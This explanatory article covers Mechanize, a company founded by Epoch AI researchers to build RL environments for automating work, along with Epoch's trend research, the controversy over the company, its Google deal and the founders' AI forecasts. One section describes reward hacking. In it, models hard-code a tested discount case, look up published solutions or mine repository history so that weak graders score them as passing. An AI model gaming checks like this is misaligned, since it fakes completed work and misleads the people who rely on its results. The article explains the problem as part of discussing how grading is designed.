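# The Mechanize controversy: AI forecasters who founded a company to automate all work

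## What is Epoch AI, and what do AI trend researchers produce?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that measures how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing and tries to forecast how it will develop. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced that they had started a company, Mechanize, to help automate all work in the economy. The news angered many people in the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

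Critics accused the three founders of *capabilities work*, which makes AI systems able to do more rather than making them safer, and of *acceleration*, which means making powerful AI arrive earlier. Some also asked whether Epoch's own research had been accelerating AI for years. Knowing what Epoch produces and who funds it helps answer that question.

### From volunteers to an institute

Epoch began as a spare-time project. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish mathematician and computer scientist, started a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and noticed that nobody was systematically tracking how the field was changing. Henshall (2024) recounts in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* that Sevilla and a younger friend, Pablo Villalobos, began going through hundreds of papers to record how much computing power and data each important model had needed. Sevilla then paused the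 PhD and called for volunteers. The group published its first big result in early 2022, and at a retreat that April its members decided to become an organisation. They chose the name with the help of a Twitter poll.

Epoch AI's launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, lists seven founders: Sevilla, Besiroglu, Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Sevilla was director and Besiroglu associate director. Epoch's mission was to "clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed", with transformative AI meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The intended readers were grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers.

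The wording has changed slightly since then. In its *Epoch Impact Report 2022*, Epoch AI said it hoped "to enable better governance" of the coming economic transition. In its current mission statement, in *Making sense of AI*, it promises a shared scientific foundation "neutral to any specific agenda". People later disagreed sharply about whether Epoch had ever been a safety organisation.

Epoch's money came mostly from a safety funder. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was already paying Sevilla when the 2022 paper came out, and gave Epoch $1.96 million that June. The foundation filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", according to the grant note reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants from Open Philanthropy that total about $13.3 million by the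 end of March 2025. Another $8.5 million followed in April 2025, the month of the Mechanize announcement, and $22.7 million in October 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety, gave $600,000 in January 2025. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy also advised the new group. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning it received grants on Epoch's behalf and handled administration. Such links outlasted the quarrel. Epoch AI's team page in March 2026, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, lists as a research advisor Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development runs out of control within a few years.

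Of the three who left, Besiroglu had been at Epoch from the start. Before that, he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival, consulted for the UK government, led strategy at the forecasting website Metaculus and done research at MIT's Future Tech Lab. Erdil was a researcher at Epoch with interests in mathematics, statistics, economics and forecasting. An older version of Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists Barnett, a computer science graduate from Berkeley, as a staff researcher. All three worked on GATE, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. Epoch published it on 21 March 2025, weeks before the announcement, with Erdil as first author and Sevilla as a co-author.

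### Counting compute

At Epoch, these people mostly did *trend research*, which means measuring how the inputs and results of AI development (computing power, data, cost, test scores) change over time and extrapolating the trends. Epoch's oldest product is a database of AI models. The researchers try to record each model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the developer's chips performed to train it. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

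Some developers publish the figure. For other models, Epoch works it out from either the hardware and the length of the training run or the size of the model and its training data. A language model's training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²² operations.

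These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI models* labels each record "Confident" (right to within a factor of 3), "Likely" (a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (a factor of 30). Because the figures span more than twenty orders of magnitude, one bad estimate barely changes the slope. Many errors in the same direction would be more serious, which could happen if the leading developers all stopped publishing details at once.

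*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that launched Epoch, analyzed 123 machine learning systems. It found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, in line with the steady improvement of computer chips, and about every 6 months afterwards. It also identified a separate group of very large models from late 2015, whose training compute started far above the rest and doubled about every 10 months.

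Results like this depend on which systems researchers include and how they group them. An earlier analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months, while another found one of more than two years for the period after 2018. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the discrepancies to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. They also admitted that they first sorted the "large-scale" models by intuition and only afterwards found a statistical rule for doing so.

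The database has since grown to more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the trend for frontier language models, the largest of their day, at growth of 5 times a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, so the main finding of 2022 has held up fairly well.

### Estimating what nobody can observe

Developers also find better methods, which let them reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers can't look up this *algorithmic progress* on a specification sheet, so they have to infer it with a statistical model. Erdil and Besiroglu developed an approach for image recognition in 2022, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text.

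They took about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each one predicted the next token in standard collections of text. Other researchers had already shown that the prediction error, or loss *L*, falls in a regular way as the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D* go up. The new study added the passage of time. In simplified notation:

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

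*Y* is the year of publication and *Y₀* a reference year. The rates *a* and *b* describe how fast new methods shrink the two parts of the error, and the researchers fit them to the data along with *A*, *B*, *α* and *β*. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as a bigger model and more data. This "effective" model size doubles every (α/a) · ln 2 years, and effective data every (β/b) · ln 2 years. Compute depends on *N* times *D*, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

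The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and kept one that predicted held-back data well. It implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer needed only a little over a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result.

The equation behind this figure treats progress as a smooth reduction in the compute needed, equal for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges that assumption. Its experiments suggest that at small scales, a decade of new algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with the 22,000 implied by the 2024 estimate. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that underlies today's language models accounts for 72% of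 the gains (on a logarithmic scale).

Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, has since accepted much of this. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho's best guess is that all software progress together cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate covers more than the earlier one, including better data and the further training that developers give a model after its first pass over text. Ho also points out that the 2025 experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and that their results for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. So there is decent evidence that progress is fast, but little reason to be confident in any particular rate.

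### Forecasts and benchmarks

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some of Epoch's timelines come from formal models, one of which gave even odds of transformative AI by 2033. Others are a researcher's own judgement of the evidence. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with roughly a 30% chance of it happening within 10.

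Part of the reasoning is arithmetic. Erdil guessed that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and calculated that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in 7 to 8 years if it kept growing at the same rate. He then judged that the real wait would be much longer, because fast-growing industries usually slow down. No dataset shows exactly how much they slow down, so a colleague with the same charts could reach a very different date.

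Henshall reported in 2024 that Epoch staff's predictions for transformative AI ranged from a decade to a century away. In March 2025 Barnett and Erdil, who later co-founded Mechanize, recorded a long podcast about their disagreement over when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In the transcript, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett says that Erdil's expectations were the most conservative at Epoch and that his own were plausibly the most aggressive.

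AI trend researchers also produce *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare AI models. Epoch runs other people's benchmarks and builds its own, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it developed with OpenAI. It also combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, though Claude led on software engineering tests alone. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering came out, so a 2-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

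### Who uses the numbers

Governments began using Epoch's work early on. The Dutch government's policy paper on generative AI cited Epoch, as did an international report on AI safety commissioned by the UK government. Both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed stricter rules on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Heim, an Epoch co-founder who had moved to the think tank RAND, told Henshall that Epoch's database had been invaluable to the people who set such thresholds. He is not a neutral source, but it is hard to see where else officials would have found the data. In 2026 the EU AI Office took Epoch on for technical consultations.

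Journalists use Epoch's charts, and Epoch aims to answer their questions within hours through a press service. Its clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are also clients, mostly for tests of their models or help with benchmarks. Safety researchers use the data for free. For example, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) builds on Epoch's compute estimates. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI.

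MIRI and OpenAI can want the same numbers because people can use the same measurement for different purposes. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. A regulator can infer that a fixed legal threshold, which only a couple of models exceed today, will soon cover many more, and can plan inspections or raise the threshold. An AI company can infer what its rivals will probably spend on their next models and order chips to keep up. An investor can buy shares in the chipmaker. Similarly, a forecast of powerful AI within five years gives a safety funder a reason to hurry and a venture capitalist a reason to invest.

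Epoch AI describes its staff as split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and acknowledges that its projects "in different capacities, advance or slow down AI development". It says it chooses them because their main purpose is public understanding. The balance between informing the public and affecting AI development surely varies by product. A chart of past training runs mostly shows people what developers have already done. A hard benchmark also gives engineers a score to improve, and a company that can run it on unfinished models can find out which of its changes work.

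## What happened in April 2025, and what does Mechanize do now?

The three founders announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that they would produce simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". They also wrote that they wanted to realise AI's potential "as soon as possible", so critics who accused them of wanting acceleration were describing an aim the founders had stated themselves.

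The founders said the AI models of the time were unreliable and couldn't carry out long plans "without going off the rails". Their remedy was to let models practise in simulations of real jobs. The simulations would cover using a computer, working with other people, coping with interruptions and finishing long tasks with no clear definition of success.

To show the size of the market, the founders cited workers' total earnings, about $18 trillion a year in the US and $60 trillion worldwide. These figures are an upper limit on what automation could be worth, and a high one for a company that simulates computer work, because they include the wages of nurses and bricklayers. Erdil's guess of $20 trillion for remote workers fits better, since Besiroglu said at the time that the immediate focus was white-collar work.

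### Who backed it, and who had left Epoch?

Besiroglu named seven backers, according to Website Planet, which cited the technology news site TechCrunch. They were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; and the investors Daniel Gross and Marcus Abramovitch.

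Dean's name is missing from the list on the 2026 version of Mechanize's home page and from the 2026 copy of the announcement, which still has its original date. But the company named Dean as a backer in *Junior Software Engineer*, a Mechanize job advert that was online in April 2026, so the early reports were almost certainly right. It's unclear why the website leaves Dean out. Dean may have sold the stake, or may not have wanted the publicity.

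Reports also differ on whether the founders were "former" Epoch researchers when they announced the company, but only Barnett was. Erdil wrote on X that he and Besiroglu would stay at Epoch for "another month or so", according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) in Fortune. So for a few weeks, Epoch employed two people who had publicly launched a company to help the AI developers that Epoch studied.

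Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed at Epoch and later helped edit an article in its newsletter about the industry Mechanize had entered.

### The reaction

Many of the replies on X were furious. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and the company "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". Another user took the news as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been contributing to capabilities work. Neither complaint depends on whether Mechanize succeeds, since the first is about what the founders owed to other people and the second is about what Epoch had already been doing.

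Amid the hostile reactions, some users congratulated Besiroglu and others responded with satire, according to AIM Research's *This AI Startup Isn’t Helping Workers It’s Planning To Replace Them*. Epoch didn't immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The press was mostly interested in jobs. TechCrunch covered the launch and the controversy on 19 April, and Fortune followed four days later. In June, The New York Times profiled the founders in an article that The Star republished as *This AI company wants to take your job*. The reporter recalled that earlier tech executives who wanted to replace workers "at least had the decency to lie about it". Newspaper readers were scandalised that a company wanted to automate everyone's work, while people in the AI safety community had heard that ambition before and were more upset about who was now pursuing it.

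### How an RL environment works

Mechanize sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks where an AI model practises and an automatic grader scores its attempts. RL trains the model by rewarding the attempts that score well.

Suppose a Mechanize engineer wants to make a task out of the software behind an online shop. It might work like this:

1. The engineer puts a copy of the shop's code repository (its program files and the record of past changes) on a sealed-off virtual computer, along with the tools a programmer would need.
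2. The engineer writes a prompt: "Let customers use a discount code at checkout. Expired codes must not work."
3. The model reads the files, edits them and runs the program to see if it works. This can take hours.
4. When the model has finished, a grader runs tests that the model couldn't see. Does a valid code reduce the price? Does the shop reject an expired one? Do the parts that worked before still work? The grader turns the results into a score, which here is simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
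5. An AI laboratory that has bought the task lets its model attempt it many times, and uses the scores as rewards to adjust the model.

The model learns in step 5. In one common family of methods, the training algorithm compares attempts at the same task. If 4 of 64 attempts pass, the average score is 4/64, or about 0.06. Subtracting that average gives each successful attempt a value of about +0.94 and each failed one about −0.06. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. After many rounds on many tasks, the model gets better at programming, including with code it has never seen.

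If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Makers of environments therefore have to match the difficulty of tasks to what current models can do. Barber and Denain, who collected answers from 18 people in the industry for Epoch's newsletter, heard that laboratories want a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. As models improve, old tasks become too easy to be useful, so laboratories have to keep buying or making new ones.

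Mechanize doesn't train models itself, and the laboratories don't always tell suppliers how they use an environment. They can also use one as a private benchmark, or collect a model's successful attempts and train another model to imitate them.

### How a weak grader teaches a model to cheat

The training algorithm uses only the score. If the discount task had a single test, which checked that the code SAVE10 reduces a $50 order to $45, a model could write a line that charges $45 for any order with that code. The attempt would score 1 even though the feature would be useless.

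Suppose 2 of the 64 attempts solve the problem properly and 10 use this trick. Then 10 of the 12 rewarded attempts are cheats, and the algorithm makes the trick more likely next time. The model may also learn a general habit of looking for whatever the grader checks and doing only that. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Reward hacking happens in practice. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might search for a published solution, or look through the repository's history for a human programmer's later fix. Their interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

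Graders can also fail honest work. *What working at Mechanize is like*, the company's guide for job applicants, describes a prompt that told the model to "push its work to the main branch when done". The model made a copy of the repository and pushed its work to the copy's main branch. The grader checked only the original repository and gave the work zero. Training on a score like that would teach the model that a good solution was bad.

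For this reason, Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time on checking. One engineer handles a task from the idea to the finished grader, which takes about a week. Ordinary tests are reliable, but the prompt must then specify details such as exact function names. A second language model with a marking guide can judge whether the new code follows the shop's conventions, but it may give the same work different marks. Mechanize combines the two methods. It also asks for a written explanation, based on many attempts, of why the best current models fail, so that it can tell a hard task from a broken one.

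### From all work to software engineering

At launch, the founders announced simulations of everything people do at work, but by 2026 Mechanize described software engineering as its current focus and the automation of all valuable work as a long-term goal. Programming is the obvious place to start because a computer can easily check much of it. It's much harder to write a grader for whether a manager handled a difficult conversation well.

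Mechanize's customers are "the leading AI labs". It has declined to name them because of confidentiality agreements, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*. In May 2026 it also released a public test, GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as an attempt to test agents on long projects that existing benchmarks capture badly. Two of the founders had already spent years at an organisation that builds benchmarks.

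Mechanize is small but pays very well. Its job adverts in spring 2026 mentioned about 20 staff, and by August it had about 35. One of those adverts, *Software Engineer*, offered a base salary of $350,000, with bonuses that could exceed the salary.

In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. These figures appear on an aggregator page, Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, but two news articles provide better evidence. PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding* attributes them to the company's press release, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) links to the company's announcement on LinkedIn. The amount raised is therefore fairly reliable. The valuation is less informative because the investors bought less than 2% of the company, and a few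 enthusiastic people can set the price of such a small stake.

Distill Intelligence also lists under Mechanize a headline about a $750 million valuation for a rival, Fleet. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, for the technology news site The Information, that Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million at about that valuation.

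At a salary of $350,000 a year, an engineer costs Mechanize about $7,000 a week before bonuses and produces about one task in that time. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually sells for $200 to $2,000, and that $20,000 is possible but rare. Unless it was losing money on every task, Mechanize must have been charging far more than most suppliers or selling the same task to several laboratories.

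### The deal with Google

In August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize about a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and get a non-exclusive licence to its technology, while Mechanize would remain independent. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) points out that the sum covered the whole deal, including licence fees and pay for the staff who moved, so it is not a new valuation of Mechanize.

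Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. It had also made similar deals before. In July 2025 it paid about $2.4 billion for a licence and key staff from Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. In May 2026 it agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license technology from the startup Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). Such deals give a large company most of what it wants from a takeover, with less scrutiny from competition regulators.

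Google had completed the Mechanize deal by 12 September. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, states that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, since August and that more than ten Mechanize engineers had also moved there. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The final price is unclear because the article gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the talks. The article also says Mechanize had lost its founding team, but not where Barnett and Erdil went.

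Less than a year and a half after the announcement, Mechanize's chief executive was working on Google's models.

### Is Mechanize too small to matter?

One defence of the founders is that Mechanize is too small to affect when powerful AI arrives. Many other companies make RL environments. Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants and customer support staff, raised $43 million in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is nearly five times what Mechanize raised the next month. Riley reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) that Mercor, a larger company that supplies training data, then bought Deeptune. Fleet builds replicas of office software such as Salesforce and Excel. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* advertises simulations of investment banking and private equity work.

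Mechanize's closest competitors also make coding tasks. They include Idler and the laboratories' own teams, which are probably more important. Barber and Denain heard that laboratories had been moving much more of this work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret. If Mechanize had never existed, its customers would have bought more from someone else or made more themselves.

Some rough arithmetic supports the defence. If 30 engineers each finish a task a week, they produce about 1,500 a year. Even at $20,000 per task, a year's output would cost $30 million. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic alone had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Mechanize's entire output would be 3% of that one customer's possible budget. OpenAI expected to spend far more, about $19 billion, on computing power for research and development in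 2026.

Nobody has measured how much this sped up AI. If we generously assume that a quarter of AI progress comes from RL environments, that Mechanize supplies 3% of their value, and that nobody would have replaced it, then progress is 0.75% faster. That brings powerful AI forward by about three days for every year the company operates. If Mechanize's tasks were ten times as useful, the figure would be about four weeks, though it would be lower if rivals would have replaced the company. The quarter is a guess, but no plausible share would raise the estimate from days to years.

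The best reply is that spending is a poor measure of influence. Laboratories have money and chips but lack good tasks. Barber and Denain say the industry's main bottleneck is making more tasks while keeping up their quality. A poor task can waste the computing power a laboratory uses on it, which Mechanize put at around $2,400 per task. Few people seem to be good at this work, and one researcher thought the best were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used", a description that fits Epoch's staff rather well. A few such people might have more influence than their share of spending suggests, particularly if competitors copy their methods.

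Google's offer fits this reply, since $1.5 billion is a lot to pay for a replaceable supplier. But the offer shows what Mechanize was worth to Google, which was trying to catch up. Helping Google catch up from third place doesn't by itself bring forward the date when anyone first builds more powerful AI, though it could if OpenAI and Anthropic respond by moving faster.

The defence is fairly convincing for Mechanize as an independent supplier, which probably moved the date by days or weeks. But it is hard to reconcile with the founders' ambitions, since a company that makes no difference can't bring about full automation "as soon as possible". It also doesn't apply to what Besiroglu and the engineers do at Google DeepMind, where they can use the same skills with far more computing power.

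## How did the founders expect AI to progress, and how have their forecasts fared?

The founders wanted to automate all work quickly, but at least two of them expected it to take decades. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, one of their investors, asked Erdil and Besiroglu when they expected a *drop-in remote worker*, an AI that can do everything a human employee can do at a computer. Erdil answered "around 2045", and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. Most people in the field expected it within ten years.

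Barnett was more optimistic than Erdil in their podcast together. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a forum post, puts Barnett's estimate at 10–15 years until AI drives substantial economic growth and Erdil's at 30–35 years or more. These figures are only a rough guide, because the person who posted the summary hadn't listened to the podcast. Erdil's estimate is longer than the 20-year forecast for an AI remote worker because he expects the economic boom to come after broad automation.

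### Ordinary work before research

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center" that would mostly do research. Erdil and Barnett disagreed, arguing in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI would create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

Their case starts with the contribution of research and development (R&D) to growth today. US output per worker grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth, to public and private R&D together. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so an AI that could do any job would generate most of its revenue outside research.

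They also denied that research would be easy to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. They predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research.

Medical scientists are a convenient example for the argument because they handle tissue samples and toxic chemicals. AI researchers do nearly all their work at a computer, so the argument is weakest for the research that most affects how fast AI progresses. Erdil and Barnett could reply that AI researchers also have to run long projects and work with colleagues, both of which models did badly in 2025.

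The essay advised AI laboratories that they would profit more from automating ordinary office work than from building brilliant researchers. Mechanize had much the same plan before it narrowed its focus to coding.

### Running out of computing power

The long timelines depend heavily on computing power. Besiroglu told Patel that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a decade, and that AI had gained a major new ability roughly once every three orders of magnitude, mastering complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning. An AI able to do a remote worker's job might need several more such abilities, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as people do.

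Besiroglu thought computing power could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the past rate, that is enough for about one more major ability. The others would require better methods, cheaper chips or a much larger economy.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, it will grow by three orders of magnitude in a little over four years and by four in almost six. The slowdown should therefore come between about 2029 and 2031. This fits with Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which concludes that compute, investment and energy use can probably keep growing exponentially until 2030. The premise is reasonable, but nobody can test it yet. Counting "major abilities" is also subjective, and someone who thinks only one is missing would get a much earlier date from the same data.

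Erdil also used the computing power of the human brain to estimate when AI's work might overtake people's in economic importance. If chip prices kept falling at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy data centres with about ten times the computing power of all human brains by 2045, which he thought a natural point for this to happen. The estimate assumes that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

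### Could AI research run away by itself?

In a *software singularity*, AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing much more hardware. For example, if AI systems doing research halve the computing power each of them needs, their laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips, and the larger team may find the next improvement sooner. Erdil gave a software singularity about a 10% chance of happening within a decade. He defined it as algorithmic progress going ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubled.

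Much of the dispute comes down to how far research labour can replace the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A standard formula for research output *R* is:

R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. The two halves give them equal weight, which is an assumption. At σ = 1 the formula turns into R = √(L · C). If a laboratory gets far more research labour from its AI systems but no more chips, research speeds up by the following factors:

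| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, the laboratory ends up with many brilliant researchers waiting for their experiments to finish. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applies similar reasoning to coding. If half of a researcher's job isn't coding, and coding can't replace any of that half, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output.

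Erdil and Barnett used an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 as an illustration and concluded that a singularity would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. That figure is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Estimates for the US economy as a whole run from 0.45 to 0.87. Erdil and Barnett said they knew of no good estimate for AI research.

Patel had more direct evidence from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computing power. They said about a third as much. In the formula above, σ = 0.7 implies that their progress would fall to a tenth, while σ = 2 implies about a third, so the answers suggest that labour can replace computing power rather well. That conclusion depends on the formula's equal weights, though. If computing power had a weight of only 30%, the same answers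 would fit σ = 1.

Erdil objected that a single researcher who loses chips still benefits from the discoveries of everyone who keeps theirs, and that nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has only a thirtieth of its chips. This is a good objection, and it means nobody knows σ to within a factor of two or three. Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong" and thought a singularity was about as likely as not if they failed. A 10% forecast of a singularity therefore implies about 80% confidence in his arguments, which seems too high.

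### Why they expected explosive growth anyway

The founders' forecasts about the economy were much bolder. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. *Explosive growth* means growth of around 30% a year or more, about ten times the modern rate.

A simple model of the economy shows why. Let output *Y* depend on technology *A*, labour *L* and capital *K*:

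Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

If a country doubles its machines and buildings but has the same number of workers, its output is multiplied by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only about 23%. Investment therefore has diminishing returns, because it doesn't increase the number of workers.

If AI can do people's jobs, a country can buy more labour by building more chips. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output (2^0.7 · 2^0.3 = 2), which pays for the next doubling. Growth no longer has to slow down, and how fast it goes depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

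c ≤ $150,000 · s^(10/7)

where *c* is the cost of building an AI that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. They put *c* at about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and 10¹⁵ operations a second for a brain. The required savings rate is then 20%, which is normal in Western countries. With 10¹⁶ operations a second the cost would be $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produced. But chip prices halve about every two and a half years, so after a decade even the more expensive AI would cost under $10,000. These costs leave out robots, which physical work would need.

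So far growth is fast but steady. It accelerates if the extra workers also do research that improves *A*. New ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually multiplies *A* by only 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. Doubling labour, capital and research together still multiplies output by about 2.5. With a constant savings rate, each doubling of the economy's inputs therefore makes them grow about 25% faster. Growth accelerates if the returns to labour and capital together (1 in the example) plus the returns to research (0.32) exceed 1, so the returns to labour and capital could be as low as 0.69.

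Erdil and Besiroglu tested the objection that some work will resist automation and hold up the rest. In their model, AI does most tasks almost for free and people do the remaining fraction *f*. Output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ has the same relation to σ as before but now describes how well one task can replace another. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold, which is 58% a year if spread over a decade but only 17% a year over three. If people still had to do half of all tasks, output would rise just fourfold. So in the founders' own model, explosive growth requires automation to be both nearly complete and quick.

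The founders believed that AI research faces bottlenecks, but they expected the whole economy to overcome them. These views are consistent because a software singularity would have to rely on a nearly fixed stock of chips, while a growing economy can build more chips, power stations and laboratories. Together, they explain why the founders thought that automating ordinary jobs was the way to a much richer world.

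### Flights, video games and revenue

Erdil and Besiroglu made several smaller predictions in the interview. Erdil thought AI would probably be able to book a flight properly by the end of 2025. He was probably right, or at most a little early, since booking a flight takes a person minutes and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. But Erdil acknowledged that this was a low bar, because hardly anyone's job consists of booking flights.

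Besiroglu said that "in five years or three years time or whatever", people would look back at what made AI able to act independently and find it fairly simple. This forecast is vague, but it suggests a date between 2028 and 2030. Patel countered with METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was then about an hour and had been doubling every seven months. Erdil replied that METR's tasks, with their clear goals and neat scores, were artificial and unlike real research.

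At that rate, the time horizon would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It uses a new set of harder tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every alternative tried, though individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Progress was clearly faster than the trend Erdil had already thought misleadingly impressive.

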